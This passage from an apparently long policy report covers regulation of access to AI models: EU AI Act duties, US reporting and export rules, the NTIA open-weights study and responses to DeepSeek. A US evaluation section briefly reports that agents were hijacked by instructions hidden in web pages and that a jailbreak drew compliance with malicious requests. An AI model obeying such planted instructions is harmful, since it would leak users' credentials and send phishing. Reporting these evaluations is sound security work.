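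Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, which require documentation for authorities and for other companies, but not from the duties on copyright and training content. To qualify, they must publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Llama's licence would probably not qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

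The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations has the same duties as one that keeps them secret, though some are much harder to fulfil, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

None of these duties requires a provider to get a licence before releasing a model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. It doesn't have to wait for a reply, and the Commission has no power to reject the notification. The public may be able to use the model before any official has. In China, by contrast, a public chatbot can't launch until the regulator accepts its filing. The EU does require checks before launch for some uses of AI, such as in certain medical devices, but not for general-purpose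 models as such.

### The power to withdraw a model

The EU's main power over access therefore applies after release. The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider, and can evaluate the model if those are not enough. Under Article 93, it may ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For AI systems in general, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, while a recall also takes back or disables what customers already have.

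On paper, the article sets a higher bar for a request to reduce risk than for a withdrawal. The Commission may ask for mitigation only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. For restriction, withdrawal or recall, the text published by the Commission requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Judges would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate and taking a widely used model off the market would disrupt thousands of businesses.

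The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Although the Commission's power is formally one to "request" action, a provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

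Only the Commission can enforce these rules against model providers, which avoids the kind of dispute over jurisdiction that undid Italy's fine. The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until a year later. Providers had until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves open what an adequate risk assessment looks like. The Commission appointed independent experts to fill that gap with a voluntary code, which it published on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it must always examine four dangers:

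- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by giving people without training the skills to make a weapon;
- loss of control over a model;
- help with large or sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

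They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Early drafts put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list, but the drafters removed it despite protests from civil-society groups.

For each risk, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until it is. Under the Code, a company that can't reach an acceptable level should hold the model back or restrict it. This is closer to a condition for release than anything in the Act, but the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Office receives a report on the model around the time of release and can question the company's reasoning, but doesn't have to approve it.

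By early August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rules on copyright. No large Chinese developer signed. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land (2025) reported. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

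Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, and Article 55 requires providers that don't follow an approved code to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing is also a poor indicator of support for the Act. Mistral signed the Code the same summer that its chief executive and dozens of other European business leaders asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations.

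### Products that companies kept out of Europe

Europeans also lost access to some AI products because companies chose not to offer them. In the four cases below, the main dispute concerned privacy or competition law. The AI Act's rules for models did not yet apply when the companies made these decisions, though the companies may have expected those rules to cause them problems.

| Product | First released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Main law in dispute |
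|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer functions | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Llama 3.2 models that can process images | September 2024 | Not licensed to EU companies or residents | GDPR |

Google postponed Bard after the Irish regulator said the company had not supplied enough information about its privacy safeguards. It launched the chatbot a month later, after adding clearer notices and more control for users.

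Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with their own. Apple said this requirement could force it to weaken the privacy and security of its devices. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that Apple had in effect admitted that its AI features would disable competition. Neither explanation fully fits what followed, since Apple brought the features to European iPhones within a year, while the law was still in force.

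Meta's dispute lasted longer. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked it to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta complied, but said that without such data its AI would understand European languages and culture less well. The privacy group noyb, whose complaints had helped bring about the pause, replied that Meta could go ahead if it asked users for consent first. Meta instead wanted to rely on its "legitimate interest", which would let it use the posts unless people objected.

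A month later Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold its upcoming image-capable models from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It planned to release them in the United Kingdom, whose privacy law was almost identical to the GDPR. This suggests that how regulators applied the law mattered more to Meta than its wording. Meta may also have wanted to pressure the regulators, and nobody outside the company can say how much each motive counted.

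Meta carried out the decision through the licence for Llama 3.2, which grants people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the image-capable models. Llama 4 came with the same exclusion in April 2025. Meta could not stop Europeans from finding copies of the files, but a company that built a business on them would risk being sued. The licence makes an exception for people who use a finished product, so a US firm could still build an app on Llama 3.2's image models and sell it to customers in the EU.

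## The United States, 2023 to early 2025: reporting rules and a decision not to restrict open models

On 30 October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, but it can only use powers granted by existing laws. Congress had never created a licence for AI models. Biden's order required developers of very large models to report to the government. It also commissioned a study of open weights, which ended in advice not to restrict them. By May 2025, the next administration had abandoned the reporting requirement and the first American export rule on model weights.

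### What developers had to report

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such risks: helping people make weapons by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts", enabling powerful cyberattacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its safeguards stopped ordinary users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

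Companies developing these models, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model cause harm.

Until the government issued testing guidance, companies had to report what they had already learned about a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

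Nobody could predict which models would be dangerous, so the order used computing power as a temporary stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's later threshold. By the formula in the previous section, a model with one trillion parameters would exceed that threshold if trained on more than about 17 trillion pieces of text. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

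Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. Training runs use perhaps 40 percent of a cluster's theoretical speed, so the job would take about a month. Officials would therefore know of any cluster in the country that could train a reportable model that quickly.

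Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents influence over industry for national defence. It lets the government demand information from companies, and wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress had meant the law to secure military supplies, not to supervise AI. But the order used only the power to collect information, so a company could report that its model had helped testers plan a biological attack and still release it without breaking the order.

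In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed to turn the duty into a permanent rule with quarterly reports. BIS kept the 10^26 threshold for models and expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies. Government testing remained voluntary for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major models before release, but the institute had no power to block a release.

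### The question about open weights

Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study what to do about open models. According to the order, these models can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", since users can remove their safeguards. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, carried out the study. In February 2024 the NTIA asked the public about the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and about what the government should do. It received 332 comments and held two public events.

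The NTIA asked whether publishing a model's weights would do more harm than keeping them closed, which is a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous. Much of the answer depends on how one counts the harm. The agency published its conclusions in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

The NTIA counted only marginal risks and benefits, and its test was stricter than the general idea of marginal risk. An effect had to pass three comparisons:

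1. With closed models: it had to be greater when the weights were public.
2. With other technology: it had to exceed what search engines, ordinary software or smaller AI models already made possible.
3. With open models already in circulation: it had to come from a future release, because the government can't take back files that people have downloaded.

An open model that explains how to grow a common bacterium adds no marginal risk if a textbook explains it equally well. One that writes convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) adds none if a closed chatbot will write the same emails just as readily. But a new open model that could break into well-defended networks on its own would add marginal risk by all three comparisons if no earlier open model could do this and closed models refused to. The NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe system does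 not make it wise to publish another.

The marginal-risk test was fair to open developers, who might otherwise have faced rules for dangers that closed models pose equally. It also made restrictions hard to justify. Researchers could study the effects of open weights only on models already published, so any estimate of a future model's marginal risk was partly a guess. The NTIA admitted this and warned that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might become available only after a developer had released the dangerous model.

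### What the NTIA found

The NTIA concluded that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information they could find on the internet. Making a weapon also takes materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill, not just instructions. The agency was less sure about future models, especially those trained on confidential data or better at reasoning through many steps. It also thought that capable biological design tools, which can produce new information instead of repeating what is in textbooks, deserved attention whatever their size.

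Its evidence on cyberattacks was mixed. Attackers could use open models to write malware, and Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, may have helped some steal employees' login details. But free hacking tools had been spreading for years, and many attackers might see little reason to replace methods that worked. The NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be better phishing. It also saw benefits for defenders, who could adapt an open model to their own network and run it without sending sensitive data to another company.

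Those findings describe the models of early 2024. The conclusion about phishing would have been out of date two years later, when Anthropic judged a model too good at finding software flaws for general release. The NTIA expected its findings to become outdated, so it did not present them as a permanent case for openness.

It also listed benefits other than security. Open weights let universities and small firms work on capable models that they could not afford to train, and reduce the market power of a few large developers. Open weights also give outside researchers much more access to a model than a hosted service does, so researchers can directly examine how it produces an answer or why a safeguard fails.

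### Three options and a recommendation

The NTIA compared three broad policies. The main arguments on each side were roughly these:

| Option | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the publication of weights | Acts before copies spread, when a restriction is most effective | The evidence did not show enough danger to justify the loss to research, competition and privacy |
| Monitor and prepare to act | Keeps the benefits while officials learn which models are dangerous | Proof of danger may come only after publication |
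| Accept or promote openness | Gives researchers and small firms the most freedom | Leaves officials unprepared if a much more dangerous model appears |

The NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. It judged the evidence insufficient to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The law firm Akin Gump, in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), summarised the conclusion more flatly as advice that the government should not restrict open weights. Open weights did remain unrestricted in 2024, but the agency had explicitly kept restrictions on access as a future option.

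Under the monitoring plan, officials would collect evidence by supporting research and by encouraging audits and disclosures, or requiring them where appropriate. They would then compare the evidence with thresholds agreed in advance. If a model crossed a threshold, the government could limit access to its weights or take some other measure.

The most useful part of this plan was its early warning of dangerous abilities in open models. Abilities usually appear in closed models first, so officials could test the best closed models and measure how long open ones took to catch up. If a closed model gained the ability to hack into power stations in January and the usual delay was nine months, the government would have until about October to repair systems or decide on a restriction. For this to work, the delay would have to be long enough for the government to act, and closed developers would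 have to let officials see what their models could do. The second condition depended partly on the reports that Biden's order required.

### The case for acting earlier

Some commenters wanted more caution. OpenAI made one of the strongest arguments, citing a case from February 2024 in which it worked with Microsoft to find and shut out five hacking groups that were using its models. The groups were linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI argued in its submission that this would have been impossible if it had published the weights, because the groups could have run the models on their own machines without contacting the company.

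OpenAI had a commercial interest in the argument because it sold access to closed models, but it is hard to dispute that a developer of open weights could not have cut these groups off. The case is weaker evidence of harm. OpenAI had itself reported that its models gave the hackers only limited additional help, which is close to what the NTIA found and suggests that the groups would have gained little from open weights.

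The NTIA also recorded a warning from experts worried about weapons. They argued that nobody can trace who has a copy of an open model, and that this would matter more as models became better at helping with laboratory work. On this view, it is a mistake to wait for evidence of harm, because publication is irreversible. Holding back a model for three months and finding it harmless would deprive the public of three months of use, but there may be no remedy if a published model proves dangerous.

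The strength of this argument depends on how good the tests are. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 5 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million, and each month of delay costs the public $100 million in benefits. A three-month delay for testing would cost $300 million. That is worthwhile if the tests reliably catch the danger, but if they catch it only half the time, the delay saves an average of $250 million, less than it costs. The NTIA had no reliable estimates of any of these quantities. Its advice to build up testing first therefore makes sense even to someone who accepts the argument about irreversibility, provided the government then does the testing.

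### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it rationed the sale of advanced chips among countries, but it also put model weights under American export control for the first time. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Firms based in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories could move weights more freely if they met security conditions. For most other transfers, BIS would presume that a licence should be refused.

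BIS feared that a rival state might use such a model for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. Its rule covered the weights but not the answers a hosted model sends to users, so people in the United States could have kept using the same chatbots.

BIS exempted open-weight models from the licence requirement. US export law generally does not restrict published information, and BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Open models were also weaker than the best closed ones. BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the strongest open model, because restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one. As open models improved, including those from Chinese companies, fewer closed models would therefore need a licence.

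Under the exemption, an American developer might need a licence to give its model weights to one company in India, but not to post them online for anyone to download, including people in India and China. Once the weights were posted, controlling who had them was impossible. BIS could accept this only as long as companies kept their most dangerous models closed for their own reasons.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. These complaints were mostly about chips. The department gave no separate reason for dropping the control on weights and did not replace that control at the time.

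### The repeal and the case against precaution

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous summer, calling the order dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Three days later he signed an order that made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy and told agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked one. BIS never completed its rule on quarterly reports.

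Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest early account of the new thinking at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and made two arguments that bear on access to models. He said heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. He also said large companies sometimes ask for safety rules because they keep out smaller competitors, so governments should ask who benefits.

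The worry about competitors applies well to licensing, which a company with hundreds of lawyers can handle more easily than a start-up. It applies less well to Biden's order, because the reporting duty on models affected at most a few companies, all able to pay for enormous training runs, and did not stop them from releasing anything. But the rest of the order was much longer and instructed agencies on discrimination, workers, privacy and consumer protection. Opponents could reasonably see the order as the start of wider regulation, even though its rules on frontier models were mild.

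Both administrations left open models unrestricted, but they differed on whether the government needed to monitor them. The NTIA had advised against restrictions for the time being because officials did not know enough, and it wanted them to gather more information. The new administration ended the main mandatory source of that information within six months of the NTIA's advice. Some voluntary testing continued, and companies could still share what they knew if they chose.

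### How the 10^26 line has aged

California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold as the order, defining a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore still had legal force in December 2026, after the order had ended.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The total includes the later stages of training, as the forum user backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If Biden's order had still been in force with its original threshold of 10^26 operations, Anthropic could have released several of the world's best models without reporting on them.

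According to a reply to backslashN, the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's statement does not rule this out, because he said only "most". The old threshold might therefore have covered the model that caused the most alarm in 2026 but missed others that were nearly as capable.

The main reason for the change is that developers have learned to get more out of each operation. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace held for the 37 months from Biden's order to Kaplan's article, the requirement fell by a factor of about 25. On this rough estimate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now need about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

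Developers have also changed how they use computing power. A language model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then practises tasks and receives rewards for good results (reinforcement learning). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Anthropic ran the tests under differing conditions, so the comparison between the companies' models is imperfect, but the figures suggest that a regulator who looked only at pretraining would misjudge which models were the most capable. Biden's order avoided part of this problem by counting all training, but like the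 EU's threshold it left out the computing power a model uses while answering.

The NTIA had noticed a similar weakness in 2024. It observed that newer small models could match older large ones, but the order's definition left out models with fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The Biden administration seems to have expected such problems, since the order directed the Commerce Department to update its criteria regularly. The department had not changed the threshold for general-purpose models by the time Trump revoked the order.

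A compute threshold is still useful because it can be applied before there is a model to test. In Kaplan's view, computing power also remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the threshold can help officials find the companies worth watching even when it fails to pick out the right models. Kaplan proposes judging the models themselves by testing what they can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors, with outside evaluators working inside the laboratories.

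California's government has also moved towards wider oversight. In November 2026 it recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's development (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In Washington, the executive order of June 2026 replaced the count of operations with a classified threshold for cyber abilities. Officials can apply this threshold only once a developer has a model for them to examine.

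## 2025: DeepSeek and three responses to free Chinese models

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On mathematics and programming tests it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had first been shown four months earlier. OpenAI ran o1 only on computers it controlled, while DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. DeepSeek also offered R1 free through an app, which within a week overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

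European regulators tried to remove the DeepSeek app. American officials kept it off government devices and began promoting American open models. China's government encouraged more releases like R1.

### An app and a file

Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model near the frontier, six months before R1. Meta has offices and customers in both the United States and Europe, so regulators in both places can put pressure on it. EU regulators had less leverage over DeepSeek, which had no office in the EU and little to lose there.

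When someone in Rome uses the DeepSeek app, DeepSeek stores their questions in China. Blocking the app does not prevent a firm in Rome from self-hosting the model, which means running the weights on its own machines without sending DeepSeek any data.

R1 has 671 billion parameters, so self-hosting the full model takes powerful hardware. DeepSeek also published smaller models trained on R1's answers, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (Luong, 2026, *Two Loops*). The smallest run on a laptop but are much weaker than the full model.

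Most companies that wanted the full model could rent it from an American cloud provider. Microsoft began offering R1 from its own data centres nine days after the release. In May 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told US senators that Microsoft did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, because the app stored data in China and risked exposing them to propaganda. Selling the model while banning the app makes sense if the main worry is where the data goes.

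### Europe: orders against the app

Italy's Garante, which had stopped ChatGPT in 2023, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The regulator rejected this in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), reasoning that DeepSeek plainly offered its service to people in Italy. It found that the company had:

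- published a privacy notice only in English, without a legal basis for each use of personal data;
- stored users' data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires;
- appointed no representative in the EU;
- left the regulator's main questions unanswered.

The Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The regulator's staff had checked that day and found that the app was gone from the app stores, but the website still worked for anyone who already had an account. Unlike OpenAI in 2023, DeepSeek denied that the regulator had any authority over it, which made the order much harder to enforce.

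Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to get around that problem by going through the app stores. On 6 May her office asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers lawful, end them, or withdraw the app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the office reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms must review such reports and decide what to do.

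The legal objection concerned only the transfer of personal data out of the EU. Such transfers are allowed only if the EU has recognised the destination's privacy protection as adequate, or if the company provides equivalent safeguards. The EU has not recognised China's protection as adequate, and the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) found DeepSeek's evidence of safeguards unconvincing, given Chinese authorities' extensive rights to data that companies hold. According to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, the commissioner's office chose to warn Apple and Google rather than fine DeepSeek because it could not have collected a fine in China.

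Apple and Google both refused to block the app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025*. A report under Article 16 is not a binding order, so they had not defied one. The Commissioner's office planned to contest the refusal through the stores' complaint procedure, and could then take the case to an out-of-court dispute body. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* fairly objects that the whole approach leaves two app stores to decide a difficult question of privacy law, and that an app could be "illegal" in one EU country and acceptable in another.

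Neither regulator objected to R1's weights, so on the day of Kamp's notice a hospital in Berlin could still download the model and run it on its own servers without breaching either decision.

### The United States: government devices and three bills

American federal agencies and states quickly restricted DeepSeek, but only for government staff and devices, so private citizens could still use the app at home. The Navy told personnel in January not to use it, and Neowin's *Germany claims Deepseek sends user data to China* mentions that NASA banned it too. On 31 January, Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices, and New York and Virginia followed in February. In March, several Commerce Department bureaus told their staff not to use it.

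Members of Congress proposed to go further in different ways:

- The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced in February, would have extended the ban to all federal agencies, as Congress had done with TikTok. Its sponsors cited a security firm's finding that DeepSeek's login page contained code capable of sending data to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company.
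- The No Adversarial AI Act, from June, would have barred federal agencies from using AI made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research.
- Senator Josh Hawley's bill of 29 January would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, with prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations.

Only Hawley's bill would have restricted the public. Critics pointed out that downloading R1's weights could count as an import, in which case the bill would have made it a crime to do what thousands of American programmers had done that week. None of the three bills became law in 2025. But in December, Congress used the annual defence law to require the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer.

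### The case for American open models

The Trump administration responded to R1 mainly by competing. In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it gave some of the same reasons for supporting open models as the NTIA had in 2024, such as private use of sensitive data and access for researchers. It also gave the newer reason that open models may become global standards, so it wanted the leading ones to be "founded on American values".

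The concern with global standards was a change from the NTIA's study. Officials now also had to consider that people who couldn't get a capable American open model would download a Chinese one. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* likewise connects the renewed interest in open models with R1. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that the support for open models surprised some observers, because members of the administration had worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

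The plan left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". The government would make it easier for academics and start-ups to rent computing power, and would encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It would also work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. The administration reasoned that American models were ahead, so rival countries would probably soon have models with the same dangers. That is a good argument for testing, but it also applies to American open models, which rivals can obtain on the day of release.

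### What the American evaluators found

The plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, to examine Chinese models for censorship, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. On 30 September CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its May update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. CAISI used 19 sets of tests to compare them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

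The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Another comparison found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices.

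CAISI found larger differences in security. It tested agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a command on a web page to forward the user's password. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

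The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the rates are less dramatic than that ratio suggests. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

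The evaluation was useful but not neutral. The White House had told CAISI to look for these faults, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January, so developers evidently gave more weight to other things.

### Why Beijing favoured open release

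DeepSeek chose to publish R1, but the choice suited the Chinese government. Luong, writing for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes three official aims: spreading AI quickly through the economy, depending less on foreign technology, and making progress despite American limits on advanced chip sales.

Open weights help with all of these. A factory in Chengdu can adapt a published model without paying to train one, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. Developers can also build on each other's work instead of repeating expensive training, which matters more in a country short of chips. Among 2025 training runs with public estimates, Luong lists the largest American one, xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 operations, about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10^25 for the largest Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

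The State Council, China's cabinet, made widespread adoption the central goal of AI policy in its "AI+" initiative of August 2025. To promote adoption, Beijing subsidised access to models, and the provinces of Gansu and Guizhou and the region of Inner Mongolia offered to cut data centres' power bills by up to half. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face. China probably both preferred this strategy and was adapting to a shortage of chips, though Luong leaves the question open.

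Releasing models openly also did little to weaken the government's political control at home, because most people in China use AI through apps, which still had to pass registration.

### Framework 2.0

Chinese officials did see risks in open models. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC released on 15 September 2025, contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of those risks. The drafters worried mainly that a flaw in a published model can spread to every product that developers build on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". They recommended only that developers and testers assess more carefully how flaws spread.

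They were more specific about weapons, worrying that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles from a model, including one that looks up outside documents while it answers. They advised developers to leave sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. To guard against loss of control, they wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. In a commentary quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

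Most of these measures work better on a hosted model than on an open one. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the circuit breaker. Filtering the training data has a more lasting effect because the excluded knowledge is missing from every copy, but a user can restore some of it by retraining the model or connecting it to a library of documents.

The framework is not binding. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that it has five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how an AI system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading into a formal standard. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator in no hurry to write new binding law. Sheehan and Singer thought Beijing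 still gave development more weight than risk, and proposals to limit open releases came only in 2026.

### Three objections to DeepSeek

Critics of DeepSeek often conflated three complaints: that it sends data to China, that its answers are politically biased, and that it can help people do harm. Self-hosting affects each differently.

| Objection | DeepSeek's own app | Self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
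| Data sent to China | Conversations and files go to Chinese servers | Removed |
| Political bias | Comes from training and from a filter in the app | The filter is gone; the trained bias remains unless someone retrains the model |
| Dangerous ability | DeepSeek can monitor users and close accounts | Remains, and users can strip the safeguards |

Self-hosting completely removes only the data objection. That objection was the main legal basis for the European cases and the usual reason for device bans, so there were good grounds for targeting the app, but it does not support a ban on downloading weights.

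Political bias stays in the weights because developers train it in. China's registration tests require acceptable answers on political subjects, and a model built to pass them can give the same answers to users abroad. The bias also varies by language. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English, so a company that tested only in English could miss most of the bias. Anyone with a copy of the weights can try to correct it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to discuss subjects the original avoided.

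A model's dangerous abilities are the strongest reason to restrict its weights, and that reason has little to do with China. The 94 percent jailbreak rate matters more for a company that puts DeepSeek in a public chatbot than for a criminal with a private copy, who doesn't need a jailbreak. CAISI acknowledged this in 2026 when it tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The same is true of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published two weeks after the Action Plan.

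A self-hosted model's value to a criminal therefore depends mostly on how capable it is. CAISI's results were reassuring for 2025, because DeepSeek was furthest behind in the cyber and software skills that an attacker would want most. But CAISI later judged DeepSeek's V4 model to be only about eight months behind the American frontier, so officials would have roughly that long to prepare once a dangerous ability appeared in a closed American model.

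## The United States, April to June 2026: cyber-capable models and an order that shut off two of them

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic trained a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. No law required that decision. Within ten weeks President Trump had set up a voluntary government review for such models, and the Commerce Department had used export law against two of them, which ended access to both for everyone, including Americans.

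### Mythos and the defenders

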